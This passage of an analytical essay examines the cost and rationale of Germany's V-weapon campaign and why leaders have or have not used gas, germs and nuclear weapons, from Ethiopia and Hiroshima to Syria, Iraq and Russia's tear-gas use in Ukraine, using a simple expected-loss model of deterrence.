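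The calculation leaves out the rockets that missed. Fewer than four in ten of the V-2s aimed at London landed in the London region, so each one that landed there cost about 100,000 marks even at Dornberger's price. At the higher price it cost more than 260,000, and the advantage over the bomber disappears, although bombers missed their targets too. By the same arithmetic, each V-1 that landed on London cost only about 22,000 marks. None of these figures includes development or the launching sites, and German accounts assigned no monetary value to the prisoners' lives.

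Estimates of what the V-weapons cost differ widely. They are often said to have cost more than the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb for about two billion dollars. *The Rocket and the Reich* (Neufeld 1995) puts the German army's rocket programme at about two billion marks, or half a billion dollars, a quarter of that. A participant on a rocket engineers' mailing list similarly claimed that the whole V-2 project cost less than a single American uranium plant (Simberg 2019, *arocket Digest V7 #93*).

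Estimates of the cost differ partly over whether to include the V-1 and the launching sites. There is also no good way to convert marks into dollars, because Germany fixed prices by decree and used slave labour. The claim that the rocket alone cost more than the atomic bomb is probably wrong, but Germany's economy was much smaller than that of the United States, so the burden may have been similar.

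A more useful measure is what else the factories could have made. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's report on the V-weapons estimated that the same effort would have produced about 24,000 fighter aircraft. A rough check using Hill's despatch gives a slightly higher total. Hill equated one rocket with six or seven fighters, so the roughly 3,000 rockets that Germany fired were worth about 20,000 fighters. Each flying bomb took a twentieth of the effort of a rocket, so the 20,000 flying bombs were worth another 6,000 or 7,000. This total leaves out the thousands of missiles that Germany built and never fired.

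### Was the campaign irrational?

The usual verdict, which Neufeld gives in the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), is that the V-2 cost far too much for a weapon that delivered only about a ton of explosive, and that Germany would have done better to invest in ordinary aircraft. The rocket killed about 5,000 people in seven months, while the Allies could by then kill several times that number in one night of bombing. In *The Myth of the German "Wonder Weapons"*, Neufeld argues that the missiles arrived too early, because a weapon that could only be aimed at a large city needed a nuclear warhead or much better guidance to matter. He is responding to the belief that they would have won the war if they had arrived sooner.

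The way Germany used the missiles also makes the campaign look more like revenge than strategy. Goebbels, the propaganda minister, had been promising the public vengeance for the Allied bombing since 1943, and the V stood for *Vergeltung*, retribution. Hill doubted that the rocket attacks had any clear military purpose. He thought Germany had launched them in September 1944, before the rocket was accurate enough, to soften the shock at home of the flying bomb's failure. He also criticised the division of rockets between London and Antwerp, which he attributed to propaganda.

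In March 1945 German aircraft had some success shooting down British bombers as they returned to their bases. HyperWar's *The Long-Range Rocket* reports that the raids soon stopped, largely because Hitler begrudged the effort of destroying enemy aircraft where Germans could not watch them fall. He seems to have cared more about an attack's effect on German morale than about its effect on the enemy.

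But the case against the missiles relies heavily on the fighters that Germany could have built instead, and Hill himself thought this comparison "misleadingly simple". Fighters needed pilots, ground crews, bases and aviation fuel, and Germany was running out of all of them. Bombers would have needed them too. The V-2 ran on alcohol and liquid oxygen and the V-1 on low-grade petrol, and neither risked a trained pilot except when bombers launched the V-1 from the air. By 1944 the Luftwaffe had lost most of its ability to attack Britain, and the missiles were almost the only way Germany could still hit London.

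This defence seems much stronger for the decision to fire the V-2 in 1944 than for the decision to build it. When Hitler gave the rocket priority in July 1943, the Allies had not yet begun their main attack on Germany's fuel plants, and more fighters might have helped to protect them. A calculating leader should have seen that the rocket was a bad investment, or at least that one-ton warheads would not do what Dornberger promised. By the summer of 1944 Germany had already spent most of the money. Hitler only had to choose whether to fire the missiles or leave them in store, and firing them cost little more.

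The V-1 is easier to justify militarily because it was cheap and made the Allies spend a great deal on countering it. According to Alexander, a tenth of all British and American bombing was going to sites connected with the missiles by May 1944, before Germany had fired any. After the attacks began, General Eisenhower gave the launching sites priority over everything except a battlefield emergency. Between early June and the end of August, Allied aircraft dropped 81,000 tons of bombs on these targets, more than three times the explosive in all the V-weapons Germany fired during the war.

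The V-2 rocket was frightening British officials before Germany had fired any. In 1943 they thought it might have a ten-ton warhead, and calculated that one landing on London every hour for a month could in theory kill 108,000 people. The rockets that landed in Britain killed fewer than three people each on average.

Germany got a real return from the V-1, but this diversion was not large enough to change the outcome of the war. According to a history of the air campaign published by the U.S. Department of Defense, some officers thought the sites were a hoax meant to draw bombers away from Germany, and others thought bombing them wasted aircraft and men. But the 81,000 tons were only about 3 percent of all the bombs the two countries dropped in the war. The invasion of Normandy went ahead, and Hill says the flying bombs never interrupted the flow of supplies across the Channel. He was also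 free to move his guns to the coast, because German bombers hardly interfered.

Hitler's larger hope was political. The National Interest's *Why London Refused to Be Broken by Hitler's 30,000 V-1 'Buzz Bombs'* says he believed that the citizens of a democracy were soft and would demand peace under sustained terror bombing. The military history website Skylighters estimates that between 800,000 and 1.3 million people left London during the flying-bomb attacks, but they did not ask their government to negotiate. By January 1945, with rockets still falling, London's population was only about 5 percent below its level in early June 1944 and rising by 10,000 a week. Hitler also had a strong reason to doubt his theory. Far heavier bombing had not made the Germans give up, so he had to suppose that the British were weaker.

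Antwerp was a better target. The Allies had captured its port in September 1944 and needed it to supply their armies, and the German offensive in the Ardennes that December aimed to retake it. The Low Countries' *75 Years Ago the Nazis Took Revenge on the Allies* treats the heavy fire on Belgium that month as part of the plan for the offensive. Bombarding a port behind enemy lines is an ordinary military operation, even if the V-weapons were so inaccurate that they mostly hit the city.

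Hill's judgment seems about right. He thought it more than doubtful that the missiles could have been decisive in 1944, whatever they were aimed at, but he would not call the people behind them fools. With defeat approaching, Hitler needed to show his followers that England was suffering too. Keeping a regime's supporters loyal for another few months is a rational goal for a dictator, and even a V-1 that hit nothing of value could serve it. The propaganda value wore off, however. According to Neufeld, exaggerated claims for the V-1 disillusioned so many Germans that Goebbels waited two months before announcing the V-2.

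### Why the threat of more bombing did not deter Hitler

Even if Hitler cared about German cities, fear of retaliation gave him little reason to hold back the V-weapons, because Allied bombers were already doing most of what they could. The Strategic Bombing Survey's summary report, reprinted by Air University, estimated that bombing killed some 300,000 German civilians, made 7.5 million homeless and destroyed or badly damaged about a fifth of the country's housing. Much of this happened before Germany fired its first V-1 at Britain, and the bombing would have continued without the missiles.

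Only the extra loss that retaliation would bring can deter a leader. In the base example, with a gain of 25 and a loss of 100, he holds back once the chance of retaliation is above one in four. If enemy bombers have already wrecked most of his cities and can add a loss of at most 20, the threshold becomes 25 divided by 20, or 1.25. A probability cannot exceed 1, so he fires even if he is certain that the enemy will retaliate.

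Germany still had a little more to lose from reprisals in June 1944. Many of the Allies' heavy bombers were supporting the armies in Normandy, and the Allies could have sent more of them back to German cities. Instead they sent them to bomb launching sites in northern France. Hitler had little reason to see this as a punishment, since it kept those bombers away from German cities. French and later Dutch civilians suffered from the attacks on launching sites. On 3 March 1945, British bombers aiming at rocket units in The Hague missed by about a mile and hit a crowded residential district.

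A threat works only if the other side believes it can avoid the punishment by holding back. The Allies were already bombing Germany as hard as they could, so they had no force left to threaten it with, and no German decision about the V-weapons would have stopped the bombing. They had good reasons to bomb at full force, but doing so meant they could not use the bombing as a deterrent.

The only punishment the Allies had left was gas, and that July Churchill asked his staff to work out what would happen if he used it. Suppose the leader in the example is sure of some retaliation, and he loses 20 if the enemy uses only explosives but 100 if it uses gas. His expected loss passes 25 when the chance of gas is more than one in sixteen. On these invented numbers, firing the missiles was rational for Hitler only if he thought a gas reprisal was very unlikely.

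Hitler had some grounds for thinking that firing V-weapons at London would not provoke a gas attack. Roosevelt's pledge of June 1943 and Churchill's public warnings threatened gas only in reply to gas. The two leaders meant to deter Hitler from using it, but their statements also implied that they would not use it in reply to ordinary explosives, however many he fired. No surviving record shows that he reasoned this way. If he did, he was nearly wrong, because Churchill was stopped by British planners' doubts about the military value of gas, not by any promise.

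### Missiles, but no gas

In the same months, Hitler fired missiles at cities and left his nerve gas in storage. The two decisions make an unusually good comparison. London was within reach, so he could have used either weapon against the same people. He had the same motives of revenge and desperation in both cases, and he was equally indifferent to civilian deaths.

The comparison rules out the explanations that Hitler withheld gas to spare British civilians, because he had become too cautious to start something new, or because he had no means of reaching London. The missiles might not have carried gas effectively, although Becker had originally intended the rocket to carry it. The tunnels where prisoners later assembled the rocket had also been used to store chemical weapons. It is unclear whether missiles with gas would have done more damage than missiles with explosive. If they would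 not have, Hitler had little to gain from switching, and doubts about the usefulness of gas explain part of his restraint.

The difference in expected punishment explains more of why Germany fired the missiles but held back gas. The Allies had already used most of their capacity to bomb Germany with explosives, but they had not used gas, and most German civilians had no adequate mask. In the model, a leader who thinks there is a 0.4 chance of retaliation fires the missiles because he would lose only 20, an expected loss of 8. He holds back the gas because he would lose 100, an expected loss of 40. He makes the same choices however cruel he is. This contrast is the best evidence in the German case that the threat of retaliation in kind had some effect, better than anything Speer or Ambros said at Nuremberg.

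Germany fired V-weapons at cities but held back gas, and fear of retaliation may not have been the only reason. Governments had banned gas by name in 1925, but they had not banned long-range missiles, which did not exist then. Both sides had been bombing cities for years by 1944, so the missiles broke no rule that was still in force. Gas would have broken the only major restriction on weapons that both sides were still keeping in Europe. A leader who followed custom without thinking much about it would therefore have made the same choice as one who feared retaliation.

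The comparison also works less well for the last weeks of the war. On 27 March 1945, eight days after Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own industry, one of the last V-2s hit a block of flats in Stepney, east London, and killed 134 people. By then even the prospect of gas attacks on German cities should not have deterred Hitler.

The rocket units were no longer under a cautious commander either. Hans Kammler, the SS general who had supervised the building of the gas chambers at Auschwitz, had taken them over the previous autumn. He kept firing explosive warheads until the Allied advance threatened to cut off his men, then withdrew them to Germany. The threat of retaliation can explain why Germany fired missiles but not gas in the summer of 1944. By March 1945 there must have been other reasons, such as the fears of the officers who still controlled the gas, the practical difficulty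 of using it, or the lack of an order to do so.

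## When have leaders used gas, germs or atomic bombs?

Germany did not use its nerve agents against enemies who could have retaliated with gas. If fear of retaliation explains that decision, leaders should have been more willing to use mass-casualty weapons against people who had none. The main cases since the Geneva Protocol of 1925 mostly fit this pattern. The tolls below are rough because the users hid what they did and the victims' governments seldom had the means to count.

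| Use | Could the victim reply in kind? | Estimated toll | What the user paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Perhaps 15,000 gas casualties | Limited sanctions for the invasion, soon lifted |
| Japan in China, gas, 1937–45 | Barely | 80,000 or more casualties by Chinese estimates, with about 10,000 deaths | An American threat that nobody carried out |
| Japan in China, germs, 1940–42 | No | Disputed, from thousands of deaths to several hundred thousand | Almost nothing |
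| United States at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | No | 110,000 to 210,000 deaths by the end of 1945 | Nothing at the time |
| Iraq against Iran, 1983–88 | Hardly | 50,000 to 100,000 casualties | UN resolutions addressed to both sides |
| Iraq at Halabja, 1988 | No | 3,200 to 5,000 deaths | Condemnation |
| Syria, from 2012 | No | About 300 to 1,400 deaths at Ghouta alone | Its declared stockpile, then two rounds of missile strikes |

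### Ethiopia and China

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. Benito Mussolini wanted a quick victory, partly to avenge Italy's defeat at Adwa in 1896. When the Ethiopians counter-attacked in December, Italian aircraft began dropping mustard gas on their soldiers, and later on villages and livestock. The Ethiopians had hardly any gas masks and no way to attack Italian towns with gas. Both countries had joined the Geneva Protocol, so its ban on gas applied between them, but Italian officials justified using it as a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities.

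Italy won in May 1936, and probably would have won without gas, though more slowly. The League of Nations had imposed economic sanctions over the invasion, but it left out oil and lifted the sanctions that July. Horschig and Tezcür (2021), in *Chemical Weapons and the Hierarchy of Victims*, write that the League's leading members made no effort to punish Italy for the gas. Britain and France still hoped for Mussolini's help against Germany. European governments had also kept quiet in the 1920s when they knew Spain was using mustard gas on rebels in Morocco. The history blog Airminded describes Ethiopia as the worst of several cases of gas use between the wars.

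Japan used gas in China from 1937. Most of it was irritant gas, which drove Chinese soldiers out of their positions so that ordinary weapons could kill them, but Japanese troops also used mustard gas, for instance against a Chinese attack on Yichang in October 1941. China had few masks and almost no gas. The US government believed that local commanders were acting on their own, but surviving Japanese orders show that army headquarters in Tokyo authorised irritant gas in 1938 and told commanders to conceal it. Japan did not extend the practice to American or British forces, who could have retaliated with gas.

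Japan also used germs. Unit 731, a secret army organisation, killed at least 3,000 prisoners in experiments. Its aircraft spread plague over the cities of Ningbo in 1940 and Changde in 1941. During a 1942 campaign in eastern China, the diseases it spread also infected Japanese troops, and Japanese prisoners later told the Americans that about 1,700 had died. These losses seem to have done more than any threat to make Japanese commanders wary of using germs.

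After the war the United States gave the unit's leaders immunity in return for their data. Horschig and Tezcür point out that no Japanese official stood trial in Tokyo for chemical or germ warfare. A Soviet court did convict twelve men in 1949.

Japan's conduct towards the Soviet Union fits the pattern less well. During the border war at Nomonhan in 1939, Japanese troops made a small, secret attempt to use germ weapons against the Soviet army, which had plenty of gas. A leader who expects an attack to go unnoticed can consider retaliation very unlikely, however well armed the victim is.

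### Hiroshima and Nagasaki

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki on 9 August. Japan had no atomic bomb, and its air force could no longer reach the United States, so American leaders did not have to fear retaliation in kind.

American leaders expected to gain a great deal from dropping atomic bombs on Japan. Harry Truman and his secretary of war, Henry Stimson, said afterwards that they had wanted to end the war quickly and avoid invading Japan. Some historians, beginning with Gar Alperovitz in 1965, have argued that Japan was already close to surrender and that Truman's main aim was to impress the Soviet Union. Barton Bernstein thinks American leaders had always assumed they would use the bomb, used it to end the war, and saw its effect on Moscow as a bonus. Historians also disagree about how far the bombs caused the surrender, because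 the Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August.

The disagreement matters more for judging Truman than for understanding deterrence, since on each of these accounts he expected large gains and almost no losses. Disapproval did little to restrain him either. American bombers had killed some 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night that March with ordinary incendiaries, and Roosevelt's pledge covered only gas. A Gallup poll in August found that 85 percent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings. The drawback came later, when the Soviet Union hurried to build its own bomb.

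### Iraq against Iran and the Kurds

Egypt was the first state to use lethal gas on a large scale after 1945, during its intervention in Yemen's civil war in the 1960s. Horschig and Tezcür say the United States knew Egypt was using phosgene and mustard bombs but left the criticism to its arms control agency. The US government had used herbicides in Vietnam and did not want to press the subject.

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 and was soon on the defensive. Iran, with three times Iraq's population, sent waves of infantry against Iraqi lines. Iraq tried tear gas in 1982, mustard gas in 1983 and the nerve agent tabun in 1984. UN investigators confirmed the use of mustard and tabun in March 1984, and the attacks went on for four more years. The Wilson Center's *A New Release from the Saddam Files*, an introduction to Iraqi records that American forces captured in 2003, describes the gas warfare as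 growing more extensive and sophisticated over the course of the war.

Iran could not respond on a comparable scale. The evidence that it used gas at all is thin, though one dataset records that it did so in 1987. Iraq's leader, Saddam Hussein, had good reason to think that gas was working. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that investigated his weapons after 2003, concluded that he credited gas with halting Iranian offensives. He also thought that missile attacks on Tehran had broken Iran's will.

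On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq that Iranian troops and Kurdish fighters had just taken. Most of the dead were civilians. The attack came during a campaign in which Iraqi forces killed tens of thousands of Kurds, mainly by shooting them.

The UN Security Council responded to the gas with resolutions that asked both sides to respect the Geneva Protocol. The United States took much the same line because it did not want Iran to win. In the simple model of a leader's choice, Saddam's gain was large, the chance of retaliation was small, and the great powers made sure that he suffered little from disapproval. Their response gave him a very clear signal that gas was safe to use.

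### Syria before and after disarmament

Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria had built up a chemical arsenal largely to offset Israel's nuclear weapons. The government never used gas on Israel, but used it on its own people during the civil war that began in 2011.

In August 2012 President Barack Obama said that moving or using chemical weapons in Syria would cross a "red line" for the United States. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. The Syrian army had been struggling to clear these suburbs for months. French intelligence could confirm at least 281 deaths, while the American government counted 1,429.

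Obama prepared to bomb Syria but asked Congress for approval first. Before it could vote, Russia and the United States agreed that Syria would give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans making, keeping or using these weapons. In *Syria Hasn't Degraded Deterrence and Nonproliferation Regimes*, Mauroni (2016) counts the destruction of 1,380 metric tons of chemicals as a significant result of outside intervention.

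It was a real loss for Assad, but it did not end the attacks. Researchers at the Berlin institute GPPi counted at least 349 chemical attacks in Syria from late 2012, about 90 percent of them after August 2013. Most used chlorine. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, recently concluded that a Syrian helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring dozens of civilians. Ukraine's Permanent Representation to the OPCW cites this finding in its *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine* (2026).

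Syria could keep chlorine because it has ordinary industrial uses, and chlorine killed far fewer people per attack than sarin. A threat aimed at the worst attacks can leave smaller ones worthwhile. Suppose using sarin is worth a net 25 to the leader in the model but carries a 0.4 chance of an American attack in which he would lose 100. His expected loss is 40, so he holds back. If chlorine is worth only 7 but carries a 0.05 chance of the same attack, his expected loss is 5, so he uses it.

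Syrian forces used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, killing about 90 people. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at an air base three days later. After a chlorine attack killed 43 people at Douma in April 2018, American, British and French forces struck again. Confirmed attacks became rare after that, but by then Assad was winning the war and needed gas less. Rebels overthrew him in December 2024. The new authorities signed an agreement in June 2025 that allows inspectors to work in the country, according to the OPCW (2025).

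### How strong is the pattern?

None of these users faced a victim who could promptly have retaliated in kind. The statistical study that credited the norm, rather than deterrence, with the decline of gas warfare counted 222 uses of chemical weapons in wars between states from 1900 to 2000. Its critics checked the dataset and found that the entries recorded how one country at war had treated another, and that most involved no gas.

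The dataset's coders found serious violations in only 29 entries. Six of those concerned germs, expanding bullets or an allegation against Germany that the dataset's source rejected. Of the other 23, 18 came from the First World War and the rest from Italy's war in Ethiopia, Japan's war in China, and the Iran-Iraq War. The dataset stops in 1990, so it leaves out the Gulf War of 1991.

Three wars fit the pattern, but that is too few to prove much statistically. The critics think gas works best against people who are crowded together, unable to move and unprotected. Modern armies are seldom in that position, but Iran's infantry were, on a long static front. This also helps explain why most recent uses have come in civil wars, since rebels and civilians rarely have protective equipment.

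Another explanation, from Horschig and Tezcür, is that outsiders care less about some victims than others. They contrast two recent cases. In 2018, after Russian agents used a nerve agent against a former spy in the English city of Salisbury, Western governments expelled dozens of Russian diplomats. When Amnesty International alleged in 2016 that Sudan had gassed villages in Darfur, nobody opened an international investigation. Horschig and Tezcür infer that states have spared Western countries because they feared the outcry. But Western countries could also have retaliated, so the fact that they were spared does not show whether states feared outcry or retaliation.

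A bigger exception to the pattern is that in many wars one side had plenty of lethal gas and the other had none, but the side with gas did not use it. The United States did not use it against the Chinese infantry who attacked in great numbers in Korea in 1950 and 1951, and kept its nerve agents out of Vietnam. Gas would have been less useful against scattered guerrillas than against crowded trenches, but that does not easily explain Korea. Fear of widening the war may have mattered there, since China's Soviet ally had gas. Public opinion and an established policy against first use may also have mattered. Knowing that a victim is defenceless is therefore much more useful for predicting who will suffer if a government uses gas than for predicting whether it will use gas.

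### Why did Saddam hold back in 1991?

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out in January and February 1991. Buch and Sagan (2013), in *Why Saddam never used chemical arms*, note that Saddam had large stockpiles of chemical weapons and had used them frequently against Iran, yet did not use them against the coalition even as it soundly defeated his army. Few cases come closer to an experiment, because less than three years after Halabja the same leader had the same weapons but faced a different enemy.

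The best-known explanation is that the United States threatened Iraq. On 9 January 1991 the American secretary of state, James Baker, met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva and showed him a letter to Saddam from President George H. W. Bush. Aziz read it but refused to take it. In the letter, Bush warned that Iraq would pay a "terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons, supported terrorism or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Baker also told Aziz that if Iraq used such weapons, the coalition would aim to remove the regime.

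Many people took the letter as a nuclear threat, and Iraqi officials later told UN inspectors that they had too. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, Bush had privately ruled out using nuclear weapons even if Iraq used gas. Baker called the policy "calculated ambiguity". Sagan (2000) reviewed the arguments about it and found inconsistent logic and inadequate evidence on both sides. He advised against such threats, partly because a president whose threat fails may feel bound to carry it out.

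The letter cannot explain everything, because the same warning did not stop Iraqi troops from setting fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells. Captured Iraqi recordings show that Saddam feared nuclear weapons long before he heard from Baker. Iddon's *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War* quotes him telling advisers, a month before he invaded Kuwait, that the Americans, the British or Israel would use atomic weapons against him "if the going gets hard". He concluded that he would have to use his chemical and biological weapons.

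Saddam expected a hard war to bring a nuclear attack whether or not he used gas, so the prospect of one gave him no reason to hold gas back. He may have changed his mind over the next six months. *Iraq versus the United States*, a book chapter based on captured records of private talks in his government, describes leaders who tried to judge what would provoke a nuclear strike and prepared for one in case they judged wrongly. Leaders who believe that only some actions would provoke a strike have a reason to avoid those actions.

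Others have blamed practical problems, which could account for the lack of gas on the battlefield. Coalition aircraft had wrecked roads, bridges and communications, and Iraq's chemical munitions were unreliable. In the week of the ground attack the wind turned and blew towards the Iraqi lines. Coalition soldiers had masks and protective suits, and they moved so fast that the ground war lasted only 100 hours. Some analysts think a few Iraqi units did use gas, though official investigations have not confirmed this.

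Practical problems do much less to explain why Iraq used no chemical or biological warheads on its missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. It fired about 90 missiles at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain and continued until the last days of the war, so its command system could still order launches. It had also prepared chemical and biological warheads, but every missile carried explosive, as Germany's V-weapons had. Those warheads might have worked badly, but a calculating leader would also have considered how Israel, which most governments believe has nuclear weapons, would respond. Researchers who have used the captured Iraqi records disagree about how much the threat of retaliation mattered, and at least one study concluded that American and Israeli threats played only a minimal part.

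Most of the evidence fits the explanation that Saddam was saving the weapons to protect his regime. In a recorded meeting in January 1991, he told officials to have chemical and germ weapons ready to use on his order, and said they were for a case of great necessity. The coalition's declared aim was to free Kuwait, so that case never arose. According to the Iraq Survey Group, he believed these weapons had stopped the coalition from advancing beyond Kuwait. He was probably wrong, because the Bush administration had other reasons to stop, including its UN mandate and the wishes of its Arab allies.

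Saddam's belief gave him two reasons for restraint. Using the weapons would have lost him the protection he thought they provided and given the coalition a reason to march on Baghdad. He could keep his regime by holding back. Hitler did not have that option in 1945, because the Allies demanded unconditional surrender.

Saddam's response to a rebellion in southern Iraq in March 1991 supports this reading. Weeks after sparing the coalition, his forces dropped sarin on Shia rebels near Karbala, although the bombs seem to have had little effect. The Iraq Survey Group reported that he thought his special weapons had helped to crush the revolt. His command system was in a worse state than in February, and he was no more scrupulous. But the rebels could not threaten him in return, and the coalition did not come to their aid.

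### Tear gas in Ukraine

Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the fighting later settled into trench warfare. Ukraine's March 2026 statement to the OPCW describes few chemical incidents in the first year. Ukrainian officials say the number rose as Russia failed to win quickly, especially after it introduced a new gas grenade at the end of 2023. They had recorded more than 12,500 incidents by March 2026 and about 14,000 by that November. If both totals were counted the same way, the pace may have slowed to around 200 a month.

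Most of these incidents involved riot-control agents such as CS, a common tear gas. Drones drop gas grenades into trenches and dugouts, and soldiers who come out for air are exposed to conventional fire. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use tear gas but forbids it as a method of warfare.

Riot-control agents are far less lethal than nerve agents such as sarin, which killed hundreds of people at Ghouta in a few hours. The effects of CS, a tear gas, normally wear off soon after exposure ends, although it can kill in a closed space. By May 2024, the Ukrainian army had reported treating at least 500 soldiers for exposure to toxic substances, and one had suffocated on tear gas, according to *U.S. Accuses Russia of Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* (Rozei, 2024). Figures from November 2026 include some 3,000 cases that needed medical care, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation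 finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026).

The American government has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War that the treaty restricts. Severe exposure can be fatal (State Department text published by SSPC, 2024), but chloropicrin too is much less deadly than sarin. Rozei reports that the United States announced the finding on 1 May 2024 and imposed sanctions on three Russian government bodies and four companies. The Kremlin denied the charge. On 7 May the OPCW called the accusations by both sides "insufficiently substantiated" and said that no member had formally asked it to act.

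The evidence on CS is much better. At Ukraine's request, OPCW inspectors took its samples to independent laboratories. In November 2024 the OPCW confirmed CS from one incident. In February 2025 the OPCW (2025) announced that two laboratories, working separately, had found CS or its traces in all nine samples, including four grenade shells, from three later incidents near the front in October 2024. It issued a third report, the *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (OPCW 2025), in June 2025. These findings identified the chemical but did not assign blame.

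On 17 November 2026, Ukraine published its own investigation of a grenade that a drone dropped on a border-guard post on 20 September 2024, and attributed the attack to Russian forces. Fenbert (2026), in *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*, reports that the OPCW found Ukraine's methods in line with its own standards. *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) cautions that the OPCW has made no finding of its own about who carried out the thousands of other incidents, and that the Russian colonel whom Ukrainian prosecutors named as a suspect on 19 November has not stood trial.

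On 25 November, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using toxic chemicals and riot-control agents in the war. They also wanted the OPCW to identify the perpetrators, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia* (2026). Another news site reported 35 countries.

Russia denies using illegal munitions. In early 2025 it alleged "discrepancies" in the OPCW's findings and questioned how investigators had handled the samples, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*. Its envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, has since called part of the new evidence fabricated, claiming that the 79-page document rests on a fake post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). The laboratory results do not depend on that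 post, though the attribution to Russia partly does.

Tarabrin also told OPCW members on 24 November that Ukraine itself uses chloropicrin and riot-control agents (RIA Novosti, *Россия передает ОЗХО данные о применении ВСУ химикатов, рассказал постпред*, 2026). Ukraine denies this, and independent investigators have not confirmed it.

Unlike Ethiopia, Ukraine could answer in kind, because its army flies thousands of drones and tear gas is easy to obtain. But the losses from tear gas are small, so even certain retaliation would do little to deter a commander who finds it useful. Ukraine also depends on Western weapons and money and would risk losing that support if it openly broke the treaty, while Russia has much less Western goodwill to lose.

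### Does small-scale use wear the norm down?

Lethal gas has often followed tear gas, which is one reason for worry. French and German troops used irritants before the chlorine attack at Ypres. Egypt in Yemen and Iraq in its war with Iran both started with tear gas and later used mustard gas. Soldiers learned that gas could clear a position, and their governments saw that outsiders would do little about it.

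Looking only at wars that ended in lethal gas makes escalation from tear gas seem more common than it is. In Vietnam, American forces used thousands of tons of CS, a tear gas, often to drive fighters out of bunkers and tunnels, but did not go on to use nerve agents. The American government argued that the Geneva Protocol did not cover tear gas, but in 1969 most members of the UN General Assembly voted that it did. The United States later joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which expressly bans tear gas as a method of warfare.

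The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) argues that the norm against using these weapons is weakening, and that governments may break it more easily because they have long seen chemical weapons as less dangerous than nuclear ones. *Rigid Structures, Evolving Threat*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, also says restraint has been under growing pressure since 2012. Mauroni was more hopeful about Syria, but he wrote before the attacks at Khan Shaykhun and Douma and most of the incidents in Ukraine.

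Russia's denials show that it still expects admitting to chemical attacks to harm it. If it thought the rule against chemical weapons no longer mattered, it would have no reason to accuse its enemy of breaking it. But denials are easy to make, and Horschig and Tezcür object that the secrecy of past attacks does not explain why outsiders did so little once they knew.

The ban on tear gas in war is clearly weaker than it was in 2021, since Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, appears to have broken it thousands of times and to have faced mainly sanctions in response. There is less evidence that the ban on nerve agents has weakened too. No independent body has confirmed their use on the battlefield in Ukraine, although the Salisbury poisoning showed that Russia has them. A Russian commander who used them at the front would have to expect a much stronger Western response and could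 poison his own troops a few hundred metres away.

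## Why have nuclear weapons not been used since 1945?

Governments have used gas in several wars since 1945, but none has used a nuclear weapon. Fear of retaliation is an obvious explanation for why the United States and the Soviet Union did not use them against each other. It explains much less about why nuclear-armed states have not used them against enemies without nuclear weapons, including in wars they lost.

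### Four answers

Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, had more faith in deterrence than almost anyone else. He argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that the bomb makes the possible damage from a war so large and obvious that leaders do not need to be wise or well informed to avoid one. A leader who miscalculates against a nuclear power may lose the whole country, rather than a province as in a conventional war. Waltz therefore expected war to become less likely as nuclear weapons spread slowly to more states.

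Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, agreed that deterrence explains why the superpowers did not use nuclear weapons on each other after the late 1950s. She thought it did not explain why the United States held back earlier, when it had a monopoly and then a huge lead, or why the Soviet Union did not use them to avoid defeat in Afghanistan. Nuclear weapons also did not deter China from attacking American troops in Korea, or Argentina from seizing the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. She argued that a taboo developed after 1945 that sets nuclear weapons apart from other weapons, so that leaders either think it wrong to use them or expect others to condemn them. She did not claim that the taboo was the only cause.

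The political scientist T. V. Paul thinks "taboo" is too strong a word. In *Taboo or tradition?* (2010), he points out that people who hold a true taboo do not discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear states have plans for using their weapons and have considered it in several crises. He attributes non-use partly to a more modest tradition, in which leaders hold back because they know how horrific a nuclear attack would be and expect that ordering one would damage their country's reputation. Paul thinks that leaders could abandon this tradition if circumstances pushed them to, and that the United States, Russia, Britain and France were already widening the conditions under which they might use nuclear weapons.

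The simplest explanation is that nuclear weapons are seldom worth using. They destroy far more than most military tasks require, they are nearly useless against guerrillas who live among civilians, and conventional bombs can do most of the same jobs.

| Answer | Why a leader holds back | Does it protect countries without nuclear weapons? | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Fear of retaliation | Only if a strong ally might respond | The leader expects no serious response |
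| Taboo | Use seems wrong or unthinkable | Yes | People stop seeing nuclear weapons as a class apart |
| Tradition | Fear for the country's reputation | Yes | The stakes outweigh the damage to reputation |
| Poor usefulness | Other weapons do the job | Yes | Only a nuclear weapon can destroy the target |

In the inequality G − N > qL, Waltz's answer depends on the expected loss from retaliation (qL), Paul's on the other costs of using nuclear weapons (N), and the last on the gain from using them (G). Tannenwald's taboo adds to N even for a leader who does not share it. Nuclear retaliation was unlikely in Korea and Vietnam, so those wars are the best cases for judging how much the other answers explain.

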